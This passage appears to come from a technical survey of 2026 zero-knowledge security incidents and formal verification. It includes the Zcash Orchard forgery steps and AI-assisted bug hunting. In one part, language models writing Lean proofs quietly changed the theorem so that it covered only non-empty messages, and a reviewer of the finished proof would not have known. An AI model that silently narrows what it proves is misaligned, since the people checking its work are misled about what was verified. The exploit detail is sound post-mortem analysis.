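Comparing γ with δ takes seconds and would expose this mistake, but it wouldn't catch a developer who made the only contribution and kept the secret number. In the example with δ = 3, that developer could still compute C = 58, while everyone else would see two different points.

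### Veil Cash and FoomCash

Around 20 February 2026, an attacker emptied Veil Cash, a small copy of Tornado Cash on the Base blockchain. Each deposit was 0.1 ETH (ETH is Ethereum's currency). According to zkSecurity, the attacker's contract forged 29 withdrawals in one transaction and took all 2.9 ETH, worth about $5,000. Veil Cash's contract checked for reused nullifiers, but the attacker could make up a new one for every withdrawal, and used `0xdead0000` to `0xdead001c`.

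FoomCash, a lottery on Ethereum and Base, had the same fault and held much more money. Within days, two people used the fault to drain almost all the tokens from FoomCash's contracts, with ten forged withdrawals on Base and thirty on Ethereum. zkSecurity says both were white hats, people who take vulnerable funds to keep them from thieves. One was a member of zkSecurity's own team, responding to a bug bounty that had been open since June 2025.

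Accounts of the FoomCash loss differ. zkSecurity gives figures of about $1.4 million and $1.5 million for the amount the white hats took. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026), a newsletter about cryptocurrency thefts, reports a loss of $2.26 million and describes attackers draining the contracts until white hats intervened. zkSecurity, which had direct knowledge of the Base rescue, says some websites wrongly reported the incident as an attack. Both accounts attribute the incident to equal γ and δ in the verifier.

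zkSecurity called these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Auditors had spent years looking for subtle missing constraints, and the first thief needed none. zkSecurity admitted that the same mistake could have happened to a project it had audited, because clients often leave deployment out of an audit's scope. It said it would now insist on reviewing the deployment code and scripts. Even a formally verified verifier contract, such as ZKsync's, can enforce only the circuit and setup that its key represents.

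The security company Dedaub then scanned many Ethereum-compatible blockchains for verifiers with the same fault. It found a few, but none had significant recent activity or funds. zkSecurity also found the fault in some public code, including an educational rebuild of Tornado Cash with 248 GitHub stars.

### The Aztec Connect theft

On 14 June 2026, a thief took between $2.1 million and $2.2 million from Aztec Connect, a private rollup on Ethereum that Aztec Labs had retired in 2023. The contract read the number of transactions in each batch from data that the proof didn't cover, so the thief could take the money with valid proofs and no stolen keys.

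A deposit to Aztec Connect took two steps. The user first sent money to the contract, which recorded it as a pending deposit. A later batch credited the user inside the rollup, and the contract subtracted the same amount from the user's pending deposit. If the user had no pending deposit, the subtraction failed and the contract rejected the whole batch. This subtraction was the only check that money credited inside the rollup had been paid in.

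BlockSec's *~$5.98M Lost* (2026), a security firm's weekly report, shows in the code how the thief avoided the subtraction. The circuit took the number of real transactions as part of the witness and correctly forced it to match the batch. But the number wasn't a public input. The contract read its own copy from the submitted data and processed only that many transactions. The thief submitted batches of two and told the contract there was one:

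| Position | Transaction | Covered by the proof | Processed by the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Harmless transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Large deposit | Yes | No |

The proof therefore credited the deposit inside the rollup, and the contract never checked that anyone had paid for it. The thief did this for seven assets, then used seven more batches to withdraw the invented balances. Blockaid's *$2.19M Drained on Aztec* counts 14 calls in a single transaction, which took about 909 ETH, 270,513 DAI (a dollar-linked token), and smaller amounts of five other tokens. The next day, someone exploited the same flaw from another new wallet and took about $88,000 more.

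An auditor who read only the circuit or only the contract could have missed the bug, because the circuit constrained the count properly and the contract's loop processed the number of transactions it was given. BlockSec recommends tying the contract's count to the transactions the proof covers. Making the count a public input would do this, as long as the contract used that value.

The flaw existed before the retirement, but BlockSec says an upgrade on 10 April 2024 opened proof submission to all users, which let anyone exploit it. The same month, Aztec Labs gave up its administrative powers so that users could keep withdrawing without its help. Blockaid's monitoring flagged the thief's preparations six minutes before the theft, but nobody could pause the contract.

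Aztec Labs received a report of an earlier critical circuit flaw in Aztec Connect on 12 September 2023 and blocked public access to the affected feature the same day. It patched the system three weeks later and paid the finder $450,000. By 2026, nobody could fix a flaw even if someone reported it, and the remaining money could still be stolen.

### A key for a circuit that no longer existed

Three days after the first theft, someone took about $2.2 million from an older Aztec contract. It belonged to Aztec 2.0, a payments product that the company had retired in 2022. The contract had an escape hatch that let users withdraw their money if the operator stopped working, as long as they proved that their coins were in the rollup's Merkle tree.

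Rekt News' *Aztec Bridge* explains the cause that Aztec Labs later published. The escape-hatch circuit used two copies of the coin tree's root, but no constraint required them to be equal. The circuit checked the coins against the first copy and passed the second to the contract, which compared it with the real root. The thief built a tree of invented coins and used its root as the first copy and the real root as the second. Both checks passed, and the contract paid out 1,158 ETH. Two more withdrawals took 150,000 DAI and a small amount of another token.

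BlockSec described both Aztec thefts as "public input binding issues", according to Protos' *Aztec Network hit by second hack this week*. The label covers two different mistakes. Aztec Connect's circuit constrained the transaction count correctly but didn't expose it to the contract. In Aztec 2.0, the contract received a root and checked it correctly, but the circuit never used that root to check the coins.

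The developers had removed the faulty circuit from their code, but the deployed verifier still held the old circuit's verification key, so it continued to accept proofs made with that circuit. Someone who audited the current code could have missed the flaw. To find out what a contract enforces, a reviewer has to rebuild the verification key from the source code and compare it with the key on the blockchain.

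The contract had another weakness. During the 2024 shutdown, someone had registered a standard test account as an authorised operator. The private keys of such accounts are public because they come with common development tools. The morning after the main theft, a second person used that account to take the last 0.76 ETH.

### Scroll and the first four bytes

Scroll, a rollup on Ethereum, found a verifier flaw in November 2026 before anyone exploited it. The first four bytes of a call to an Ethereum contract normally select which of its functions to run. According to Scroll's report on the repair, the first four bytes of a user's proof could select a different function of the OpenVM verifier. That function might finish without an error and without checking the proof, and a calling contract that took the lack of an error as approval would then accept a false result.

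Scroll received the report through its bug bounty programme on 3 November and registered a repaired verifier on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Scroll Says 748 Finalizations During Vulnerability Period Used Regular Proofs* (2026). It rechecked all 748 finalizations (cases where the contract accepted a proof and made the results final) from the vulnerable period. All of them used regular proofs, and Scroll found no exploitation. This is better evidence that a bug went unexploited than the absence of known attacks on an under-constrained circuit, because an attacker would have had to start the proof with the wrong function's four bytes, and submitted proofs remain on the blockchain for anyone to inspect.

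In normal operation, only provers that Scroll has approved can submit proofs, so an attacker would have needed to control one of them. An attacker could otherwise have used enforced batch mode, which lets users submit batches and proofs themselves if the operator stops serving them, but Scroll says this mode never opened. In April 2025, Scroll had cited the same protection in saying that a serious OpenVM bug posed little danger, because outsiders could not run its sequencer (the program that orders transactions) or its provers.

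Scroll restricted who could submit proofs, which kept attackers from exploiting its flaw, whereas Aztec Connect's flaw became exploitable when submission was opened to everyone. But this restriction makes users depend on the operator as well as the proof. According to L2BEAT, Scroll's users had also lost a separate check on the operator in June 2026, when a group of four team members, any three of whom can act, replaced its independent security council. Enforced batch mode is supposed to protect users when the operator fails, but if it had opened before the repair, it would also have given attackers access to the faulty verifier.

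## The Zcash Orchard flaw and AI-assisted discovery (2026)

In May 2026, Zcash's developers learned that Orchard, the pool holding most of Zcash's hidden coins, would have accepted forged spends at any time in the previous four years because a Halo2 circuit was missing a constraint. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher, found the flaw with an AI model that Anthropic had released the day before. Scroll could search its public record of submitted proofs and see that nobody had exploited its bug, but Zcash's developers could not check Orchard this way.

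### One note, one nullifier

Zcash calls a hidden coin a note. To prevent double-spending, the circuit must ensure that each note can produce only one nullifier. BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) describes the chain of values that should guarantee this.

Each wallet has a secret nullifier key, nk, and a key ak for checking the owner's signatures. It combines them with a random value, rivk, to get the incoming viewing key, which lets the wallet recognise payments:

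ivk = Commit(ak, nk, rivk)

An address contains a value that determines a curve point g_d, together with a second point

pk_d = [ivk] g_d

where [ivk] g_d means g_d added to itself ivk times. The sender locks the note to this address. When the owner spends the note, they compute its nullifier from the note's data and nk.

The note doesn't contain nk, so the circuit has to check nk indirectly. It makes the prover derive ivk from nk, then checks that pk_d = [ivk] g_d. A false nk leads to a different ivk, and multiplying g_d by that ivk gives the wrong point, so the check fails if the circuit does the multiplication properly.

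### A base point tied to nothing

Halo2's multiplication gadget works through the bits of the multiplier, doubling a running total and adding the base point as it goes. To save constraints, it uses a cheaper addition formula for the middle part of this work. Each row of that part needs its own copy of the base point's coordinates, and these two lines supplied them (with some arguments omitted):

```
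region.assign_advice(|| "x_p", ..., || x_p)?;
region.assign_advice(|| "y_p", ..., || y_p)?;
```

Like Circom's `<--`, `assign_advice` fills in a value without constraining it. A separate constraint required every row in this part to use the same base point, but nothing required that point to be g_d. A dishonest prover could therefore choose any point B and use it throughout.

The rest of the multiplication still used g_d. According to the account by Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), which led the repair, *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated*, the gadget computed

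[a] g_d + [b] B

instead of [ivk] g_d. The numbers a and b must add up to ivk, because an honest prover sets B = g_d and gets the right answer. A forger could spend the same note again as follows:

1. Choose a false nullifier key, nk′.
2. Compute ivk′ = Commit(ak, nk′, rivk), as the circuit requires, and split it into a and b.
3. Set B = [1/b] (pk_d − [a] g_d), so that the result of the multiplication is pk_d.
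4. Compute the nullifier from nk′.

SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54496* gives a simpler version in which B replaces g_d everywhere, so that B = [1/ivk′] pk_d. In both versions, the forger divides by a number they know, modulo the known size of the curve's group, so they never have to solve the hard problem of recovering a multiplier from two points.

A small example uses numbers modulo 97 in place of points. Let g_d = 5 and ivk = 8, so pk_d = 40. A false key gives ivk′ = 11, for which honest multiplication would produce 55 and fail the check. Suppose the faulty part of the gadget handles 8 of the 11. The forger then needs a B for which 3 · 5 + 8 · B = 40, so 8 · B must be 25. B = 88 works because 8 · 88 = 704 ≡ 25. The check passes and the note has a new nullifier, with a different one for every other false key.

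The flaw also allowed theft. Because ivk also depends on ak, a thief could substitute their own signing key and authorise a payment from someone else's note. According to the developers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the thief would need to know the note's contents, which they could learn from the owner's viewing key. A thief who broke into a software wallet could therefore have stolen money even if the owner kept the spending keys on a linked hardware wallet.

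The repair replaced `assign_advice` with `copy_advice` in the first row. `copy_advice` fills in the value and adds a copy constraint, which requires the cell to equal another cell in the table, here the one holding the real base. The existing constraint between rows then ensures that the remaining rows use the same base.

Changing the circuit also changed its verification key, which is built into Zcash node software. A node using the old key would reject proofs from the repaired circuit and could still accept forged ones. All nodes therefore had to switch at the same block, in a hard fork, a rule change that leaves old software unable to follow the new chain. Updated nodes keep the old key, under the name `InsecurePreNu6_2`, to check transactions from before the fork.

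### Five days from discovery to repair

Orchard opened on 31 May 2022. Hornby found the flaw on the evening of 29 May 2026 and reported it to ZODL just before midnight. Three ZODL engineers confirmed it within hours.

Before releasing the repair, they asked miners to install a temporary rule that rejected every Orchard transaction. Anyone who read the repaired code could have worked out the flaw and attacked nodes that hadn't upgraded, whereas the temporary rule revealed that Orchard had a problem but hid the cause. The first attempt to activate the rule failed because of coordination problems, and ZODL had to produce a second patch. Orchard was then closed for about a day until the hard fork.

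Published accounts give different dates for the repair, partly because the main steps happened late in the evening in North America:

| Step | US Mountain time | UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Hornby reports the flaw | 29 May, 23:53 | 30 May, 05:53 |
| Orchard transactions stop | 1 June, about 21:30 | 2 June, about 03:30 |
| Orchard reopens with the repaired circuit | 2 June, 22:05 | 3 June, 04:05 |

After the upgrade, users reported in the forum thread under ZODL's account that exchanges and block explorers were still following the old chain and that some people couldn't send money from their wallets.

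ZODL stressed in its account that the total supply was safe. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) stated more bluntly that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit ZEC inside Orchard without detection. It was written on 4 June for Shielded Labs, the organisation that had hired Hornby. ZEC fell 31% in 24 hours, according to The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting; ZEC drops 31%*. Users learned of the flaw within a week of its discovery, compared with eleven months for the BCTV14 flaw.

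### What Ironwood can settle

On 28 July, Zcash opened a new pool called Ironwood and restricted Orchard to withdrawals. ZODL explains in *What is the Ironwood shielded pool?* that nobody can look inside Orchard for counterfeit coins, so the only place to check is where coins leave the pool.

Orchard already had a turnstile to stop more coins leaving than had entered. Ironwood ended payments within Orchard, where forged notes could otherwise have kept passing between users. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One* reports Zooko Wilcox's argument that this made the supply verifiable from the first block. He put Orchard's legitimate contents at 4.5 million ZEC. Any excess can neither leave nor circulate, so anyone running a full node can confirm that the usable supply is within its limit.

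Wilcox distinguished this from the question of whether anyone had forged coins. The investment firm Galaxy went further and said that Ironwood had permanently quarantined any counterfeit coins. That is wrong if the forger withdraws first, because the last honest owners to withdraw then bear the loss, as they would have in Sprout. A participant in the forum thread under Shielded Labs' disclosure raised this objection before Ironwood existed.

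CoinGape's *Zcash Urges $300M ZEC Migration From Sapling Over Security Fears* (2026) reported in late November that Ironwood held about 85% of all shielded ZEC. That figure is little evidence about past forgery, since some of those coins may never have been in Orchard. In *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?*, ZODL says that lost keys will probably keep the migration from ever reaching 100%, and that the coins left behind aren't a sign of forgery. As in Sprout, however, those coins could also keep a shortfall from being detected.

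The turnstile itself had a bug for part of this period. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) describes the fault, which affected zcashd, one of Zcash's two node programs, from August 2024 to April 2026. A zcashd node that received a block header it had already seen could lose track of the pool balances and then skip the turnstile check. Nodes often receive duplicate headers, so this could happen without an attack. A forger could in principle have combined this bug with the Orchard flaw to withdraw more than the pool held. Zebra, the other program, would have rejected those blocks, as would any newly synchronised copy of zcashd, and the chain would have split publicly. No such split occurred, so having two independent programs gives good reason to trust the total, even though one of them could fail to enforce it.

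### How unlikely was an attack?

A forged nullifier looks the same as an honest one, and Orchard's privacy hides the keys used to produce it. According to OSV's text, investigators could look for suspicious patterns, such as transactions that seem to duplicate notes and then merge them, but ordinary private payments vary too much for this to be conclusive. Wilcox and colleagues agree that no cryptographic test can settle whether anyone forged coins, but they argue from circumstantial evidence that nobody did.

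They point out that the flaw had escaped years of scrutiny by leading cryptographers. *Zcash NU5 Cryptography Review* (Alimi, Kircanski and Pornin, 2021) records that NCC Group, a security company, reviewed both the specification and the code before launch. Hornby himself was among the people the report was prepared for. BCTV14's flaw had also escaped expert scrutiny. But a thief who found the Orchard flaw would have had good reason to keep quiet, so the absence of reports shows only that nobody honest had found it.

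Wilcox and colleagues also argue that Hornby probably found the flaw before any attackers did because he had exceptional skill, custom software and the newest AI tools, which they describe as available only to well-intentioned security researchers. Other accounts mention Anthropic's release of the model on 28 May but no such restriction. Either way, a head start in late May 2026 does not show whether an attacker had found the flaw in the previous four years. Neither does the developers' quick fix, which Wilcox and colleagues also cite.

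BlockSec's report that audits with older models had missed the flaw offers somewhat better support. Before 28 May, an attacker relying on AI probably had no better tools than the auditors did. But an unusually capable person could have found the flaw by hand, and a patient forger could have withdrawn small amounts without ever reaching the turnstile's limit. An attack seems unlikely, but nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. Arthur Hayes, a prominent investor, took the same view and sold all his ZEC anyway. Asianet Newsable's *Zcash's Ironwood Upgrade Activates Tomorrow After 60-Day 'Wartime Mode' Sprint* quotes him as wanting "perfection, not improbability" from private money.

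Ironwood can't fully remove this worry because its own circuit must also be sound. Asianet Newsable reports that 51 developers produced the upgrade and the software around it in 60 days without a weekend off, a pace that would normally make mistakes more likely. The developers have tried to prevent mistakes with formal verification.

### What the model did and what Hornby did

Shielded Labs hired Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws in Zcash. He had worked as a security engineer at the Electric Coin Company and knew the protocol well. According to Cryptocurrency & Blockchain News' *How One Guy Used Claude Code to Discover a Billion-Dollar Bug* (2026), he built a set of AI agents called `zcash-full-stack-auditor`, ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, and told it to look for failures of soundness and zero knowledge in Halo2 and the Orchard circuit.

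At about 6 p.m. on 29 May, one agent flagged a possible way to spend Orchard notes twice. Hornby then used Claude to write an attack on a similar circuit before trying the real one. He ran the finished attack on a private test network with the same rules as the public one, doubling a note's value until his wallet held more than 10 million ZEC. The complete exploit took about six hours, and Claude reportedly needed only a few hints.

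The model found the suspicious code and wrote much of the exploit. Hornby chose the target, built the framework, tested the result under realistic conditions and reported it to people who could fix it. CryptoSlate's *AI-assisted Zcash flaw exposes the supply integrity gap* notes that Zcash has not independently verified how much the AI contributed. ZODL's engineers did confirm the flaw itself.

### When models miss bugs or raise false alarms

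On the day Hornby made his discovery, the security company Least Authority delivered the results of its own AI-assisted audit of Zcash. It had spent seven weeks on five code repositories, including Halo2 and Orchard. Agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4 searched for bugs for two to three weeks, and the auditors spent the last three weeks checking the results and writing reports. They confirmed 47 issues, including 11 in the Orchard repository and two in Halo2's. Least Authority's public summary doesn't describe the issues, but the developers credit the base-point flaw to Hornby.

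Least Authority says its project ended one day after the release of Opus 4.8, so it couldn't use that model. The newer model may have made the difference, but Hornby also searched a much narrower target, with different software and his own knowledge of the protocol. Least Authority suggests that future audits concentrate on the most critical components. Separating these effects would require running both models on the old code several times each, with the same instructions.

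Least Authority also rejected many duplicates and false positives. The agents tried to verify some leads with tests and exploits, but experienced auditors still had to review them by hand. Searches that take little effort to run can therefore create a lot of work for skilled reviewers, particularly volunteer maintainers who receive unchecked reports from strangers.

After the repair, zkSecurity (2026) spent a week auditing Orchard and Halo2 with two consultants and its AI scanner, zkao, which later found the OpenVM pairing bug described above. The scanner flagged two weaknesses in Halo2's gadgets. In the first, a developer could pass the same secret multiplier to two multiplications and assume that both used it, but a dishonest prover could use different values, such as 5 and 11. In the second, a prover could return the negative of the correct point when Sinsemilla, a hash function used in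 Orchard, was given an empty message. Neither weakness affects Orchard, which doesn't rely on the multiplication gadget to keep two multipliers equal and never hashes an empty message. They could still harm another project that reused the gadgets.

zkSecurity used language models to help translate the Orchard circuits into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The Sinsemilla bug made it impossible to prove that the hash was correct for every message, so the models wrote a version that accepted only non-empty messages. That version could be proved correct, but the original Rust code still had the bug. This did no harm in Orchard's case, but a reviewer who looked only at the finished proof wouldn't have known that the models had changed what was being proved.

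The practitioners Kolozyan and colleagues surveyed mostly doubted that existing tools, including language models, could catch mismatches between a circuit and its intended meaning. They had more confidence in tools for finding under-constrained circuits, the type of flaw found in Orchard. Language models are also useful because they can read Halo2's Rust code, its comments and the Zcash specification, while analysers built for Circom can't run on Halo2 circuits.

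The events of 2026 support trusting a model's report of a flaw more than its failure to find one. Hornby could test Opus 4.8's report by running an exploit and watching his balance grow. Earlier audits had reported nothing about the same two lines of code, and their clients had no comparable way to check whether the lines were safe.

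## Formal verification of circuits and verifiers (2023–2026)

Formal verification could give those clients a better answer than an audit that finds nothing. Someone specifies precisely what a component must do and proves that it does so for every possible input, and a program checks every step of the proof. Most projects in this field use Lean, which zkSecurity also used to model the Orchard circuits. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, establishes only that the theorem follows from its assumptions. People still have to judge whether the theorem describes the deployed system.

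Kolozyan and colleagues divide the soundness of a zkVM into three theorems:

- Constraint correctness: every witness that satisfies the constraints corresponds to a real execution under the processor's rules.
- Proof-system soundness: a dishonest prover can't produce an acceptable proof of a false statement, except with a stated probability such as 2^−128.
- Verifier correctness: the deployed code rejects invalid proofs, as the verifier in the soundness proof does.

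The Orchard flaw violated constraint correctness, the BCTV14 flaw violated proof-system soundness, and SP1's missing check on array dimensions violated verifier correctness. For systems based on FRI, a formal proof can certify only the proven security level, not the conjectured one. A zkVM that uses recursion also needs verifier correctness for the verifier inside its circuit. Proving all three properties would not have prevented Aztec Connect from losing money, because its contract ignored a transaction that a valid proof covered.

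### What the machine checks

The zero test described earlier is small enough to verify in a few lines. In Lean, constraint correctness for this circuit looks like this:

```
theorem zero_test_sound {F : Type} [Field F] [DecidableEq F]
    (x inv out : F)
    (h1 : out = -x * inv + 1)
    (h2 : x * out = 0) :
    out = if x = 0 then 1 else 0 := by
  by_cases hx : x = 0
  · simp [h1, hx]
  · rw [if_neg hx]
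    exact (mul_eq_zero.mp h2).resolve_left hx
```

Here x, inv and out can be any elements of any field. The assumptions h1 and h2 are the circuit's two equations, and the line after them is the claim. Everything after `by` is the proof, which has two cases:

1. If x = 0, then h1 becomes out = 0 + 1 = 1, as claimed.
2. If x isn't 0, then h2 makes x · out zero. In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is, so out = 0.

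In the field of 97 elements, a computer could instead try all 912,673 combinations of the three values. The fields that real systems use are too large for that, but the two-case proof works there too. If the developer had forgotten the second equation, h2 would be missing and nobody could finish the second case, because the theorem would be false.

The theorem describes which solutions exist. zkSecurity's *Comparison of formal verification frameworks for arithmetic circuits* notes that such frameworks don't address whether the prover knows a solution. The proof system has to ensure that the prover knows one.

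Soundness alone also allows useless circuits. A circuit that requires 1 = 0 is sound for any specification, because no witness satisfies it. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen point out in *zk.golf* (2026) that a language model asked for the smallest sound circuit would probably return one like this. A completeness theorem rules out such circuits because it shows that every legitimate input has a satisfying witness. For the zero test, such a witness can set inv to the inverse of x, or to 0 when x is 0.

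### From running code to a formal model

Lean checks statements about a model, while the deployed circuit is usually Rust code. Kolozyan and colleagues distinguish four ways of getting a model, each of which leaves something different to trust:

| Method | How it works | What people must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A tool records the equations that the code generates | The extraction tool |
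| Translation | A compiler converts the code or its constraints through an intermediate language | The compiler |
| Hand-written model | A person or AI rewrites the component in the proof assistant | That the model matches the code |
| Correctness by construction | The developer writes the circuit itself in the proof assistant | Any later step that turns it into running code |

With any of these methods, people must also trust the kernel, the specification and the wording of the theorems.

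Extraction stays closest to what the prover and verifier use, but it can produce unwieldy equations. Nethermind's *From CertiPlonk to zkVMs* describes a circuit for the hash function Poseidon2 whose expressions had billions of terms when written out in full. Nethermind stored each repeated part once, which reduced the expressions to about 3,000 named parts.

Extraction also helped Nethermind find a bug in a circuit for Keccak-256, Ethereum's main hash function. Its tool, Halva, combines a Halo2 circuit's equations, copy constraints and lookups into one Lean file. Nethermind reports the bug in *Formal Verification of Halo2 Circuits in Lean*, and Kolozyan and colleagues identify the circuit as Scroll's and call the bug critical. The Orchard flaw was a missing copy constraint, so the same kind of extraction should have produced a model in which nobody could prove that the multiplication was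 correct.

RISC Zero uses translation, and its developers run Picus as part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that accompany code changes. This keeps the results current, but Picus checks only that a circuit allows one answer, not that the answer is right. Separately, Nethermind's *Towards formal verification of the first RISC-V zkVM* (2025) verified selected RISC Zero components in Lean to show that the approach was feasible. SP1's developers also use Picus and, according to Veridise's *Inside SP1 with Tamir Hemo*, add small annotations where a value may legitimately vary.

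Researchers wrote a model of Jolt by hand in ACL2, another proof assistant. Jolt gets the results of many instructions from lookup tables, and the researchers proved properties of those tables. They also compared the model's tables with the Rust code, testing every input for tables with at most 2^16 entries and random inputs for larger ones, so they could have missed a rare difference in the larger tables.

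The ACL2 proofs didn't cover Jolt's verifier, where zkSecurity describes a soundness bug. The prover sends a polynomial and claims a value for it at a random point. The verifier should evaluate the polynomial at that point and compare the result with the claim, but it used the claimed value without checking it, so a prover could claim a false value even if the lookup tables were correct. For example, modulo 97, the polynomial 3 + 5X equals 13 at X = 2, but a prover could claim 40.

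Correctness by construction removes the gap between model and circuit but requires rewriting the circuit. zkSecurity developed Clean, a circuit language embedded in Lean, for building circuits this way. Dell'Immagine and Hall-Andersen describe giving Claude Opus 4.7 a hand-written specification of part of the hash function SHA-256. Claude took a couple of nights to write a circuit with soundness and completeness proofs. When asked to make the circuit smaller, it sometimes tried unsound shortcuts, then abandoned them because it couldn't prove them correct.

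### SP1 Hypercube: 62 instructions claimed, 51 verified

In October 2025, Succinct and Nethermind announced that they had verified the "entire core" of SP1 Hypercube, a new version of SP1. Succinct's *Formal Verification of SP1 Hypercube* lists the 62 instructions that the teams compared with the official RISC-V specification. It also lists what they assumed without proof, including the extraction tool and the links between tables.

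Seven months later, Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, published by the Ethereum Foundation, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of the 62:

| Instructions | Claimed | Verified | What was wrong with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, logic and comparison | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps, branches and address constants | 10 | 7 | Two had no theorem, and one theorem excluded valid inputs |
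| Loads and stores | 11 | 4 | One had no theorem, and six proofs were unfinished |

Each theorem concerns one row of a table. The theorem for addition shows that if a row satisfies the constraints, isn't padding and starts from the same state as a reference processor, both end in the same state. Linking millions of rows into one execution requires further proofs.

The contradictory theorem was for SLTI, which tests whether a register is less than a constant. Someone had copied an assumption from another instruction's proof, so the theorem's assumptions required one column to be both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy this, so Lean would have accepted any conclusion, including that 3 is less than 2. The circuit was correct, and the intended theorem was easy to prove after the copied assumption was removed.

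All six unfinished load proofs used `sorry`, Lean's marker for a missing proof. Four of them also had the wrong specification. For example, one compared a two-byte load with a single-byte load, so finishing the proof wouldn't have verified the real instruction.

The theorem that excluded valid inputs missed a bug in SP1's implementation of JALR. This instruction jumps to an address computed by adding a constant to a register and clearing the lowest bit of the result. If the sum is 101, the program should jump to 100. SP1 didn't clear the bit, so the address stayed at 101 and failed a check that it was divisible by 4, which crashed the prover. The theorem left out this case because it assumed that the sum was divisible by 4. Gunton found the bug by running the standard RISC-V tests, of which SP1 passed 62 out of 64. It was a completeness bug, so an attacker could have used it to stop the prover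 but not to forge a proof. Succinct fixed it in version 6.1.0.

The proofs also take four statements as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. One is that SP1's optional memory protection is off. The constraints include

(is_real − is_trusted) · (m − 1) = 0

where is_real marks a row that isn't padding, is_trusted makes the circuit look up the row's instruction in the program, and m is 1 when memory protection is on. If m = 0, the two flags must be equal, so the circuit looks up every real instruction. If m = 1, the equation holds for any flags, and a row can skip the lookup. The proofs therefore don't cover SP1 with memory protection on.

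Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks found the contradictory theorem and the wrong specifications by having an AI agent list every theorem's assumptions and conclusion and compare them with the RISC-V specification. Reading a theorem takes much less work than reading its proof, but it is still necessary because the kernel has no independent definition of what a load instruction should do.

A later project redid the verification in Clean. According to *SP1 Lean*, the project's page in Lean's package index, Reservoir, the soundness proofs are complete, and the project also proves that its constraints match those extracted from SP1. Five completeness proofs remain unfinished, and the developers say the work isn't yet an end-to-end proof. Both projects concern the instruction circuits, so neither would have caught the recursion bug in SP1 versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.2.

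### What OpenVM's proofs assume

OpenVM's verification does more to link the rows. Sun reports in *Formally Verifying the OpenVM RISC-V Extension* (2026) that Nethermind and OpenVM's developers verified all 45 instructions in its 32-bit set and found no circuit bugs. Nethermind also proved that memory behaves consistently if the records of memory accesses cancel.

Each access removes a record of the old value and adds a record of the new one with a later time. Suppose an address has held 5 since time 3. A read at time 8 removes (5, time 3) and adds (5, time 8). To make the read return 7, a dishonest prover would have to remove (7, time 3), which was never added, so the records would not cancel. Times must increase because otherwise a false access could remove and add the same record, cancelling itself. Given these rules, Nethermind proved that the accesses to each address form a single chain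 in time order.

The proof assumes that the records cancel. In the running system, the lookup argument is supposed to enforce this with random challenges, but the Lean project didn't prove that the argument is sound. The theorem also requires fewer lookups than the field has elements. For instance, 97 copies of the same false record add up to zero modulo 97, so they would appear to cancel without any matching record.

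These proofs also don't cover the pairing bug described earlier, which was in a library used by programs that run on OpenVM. Nethermind is applying the same method to Pico and so far has 62 theorems for its 64-bit instructions and 45 for its 32-bit ones.

In August 2026, Sun announced proofs for OpenVM's hash circuits in *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits*. OpenVM's developers wrote reference specifications from US government standards and had an AI agent write the proofs. A tool called comparator checked that the agent hadn't changed the theorems it was supposed to prove. The developers still have to trust the extraction, the specifications, the kernel and comparator.

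### Proof systems and verifier code

Formal verification of proof-system soundness and verifier correctness is much less developed. ArkLib and VCVio are Lean libraries for formalising the building blocks of proof systems, including FRI and the Fiat–Shamir transform. Kolozyan and colleagues found that nobody had yet connected such a library to a production proof system, but there has been progress on individual components. For example, Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* lists a proof that links ArkLib to Plonky3's Rust code for a FRI folding step, in which the prover combines the even and odd parts of a polynomial.

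In the most advanced result on a verifier, Nethermind showed that the on-chain verifier contract for ZKsync Era, a rollup, matches a specification, using EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptography. But nobody had proved that the specification was sound. If it left a public input out of the Fiat–Shamir hash, a contract with the same omission would still match it. The faulty hashing instructions in the Bulletproofs paper show that specifications do contain such mistakes.

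### What was verified for Ironwood

The Zcash developers' documentation describes Ironwood as running "a formally verified Orchard circuit". The protection this gives depends on which theorems were proved and on how closely the Lean model matches the Rust circuit. A model can differ from the code, as zkSecurity's model of the Sinsemilla hash differed from the Rust gadget.

Another Lean project shows why people should specify what they have verified. By early May 2026, a developer known as oxarbitrage had described models of Orchard's components, from its elliptic curves up to its Halo2 gadgets, in *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack*. The proofs didn't use `sorry`, but they left some facts as axioms. Hornby found the missing constraint in the deployed circuit later that month. A model based on the specification can miss such a flaw because the specification has only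 one base point and therefore nothing to link. Verifying the protocol's mathematics is worthwhile, but it doesn't check the Rust code, where two lines omitted the constraint.

### False premises and faulty checkers

In July 2026, zkSecurity launched zk.golf, a contest to build the smallest verified circuits. Contestants submit a circuit with Lean proofs of soundness and completeness, and software checks the proofs. According to a brief news item, *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits*, a group called QED Audit took over the leaderboard through a loophole. The group apparently made the theorems' premises false, but the item is tentative about this explanation, and QED Audit's own account is a social media post.

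If the explanation is right, completeness didn't provide its usual protection. A circuit that requires 1 = 0 normally fails the completeness theorem because it rejects legitimate inputs. But completeness is also an "if … then" statement, so it holds automatically when its premise is impossible. A contestant who could make the premises of both theorems impossible could "prove" a useless circuit sound and complete. One defence is to require an example that meets all of a theorem's assumptions. This would also have exposed the SLTI mistake, since no row meets all of its assumptions.

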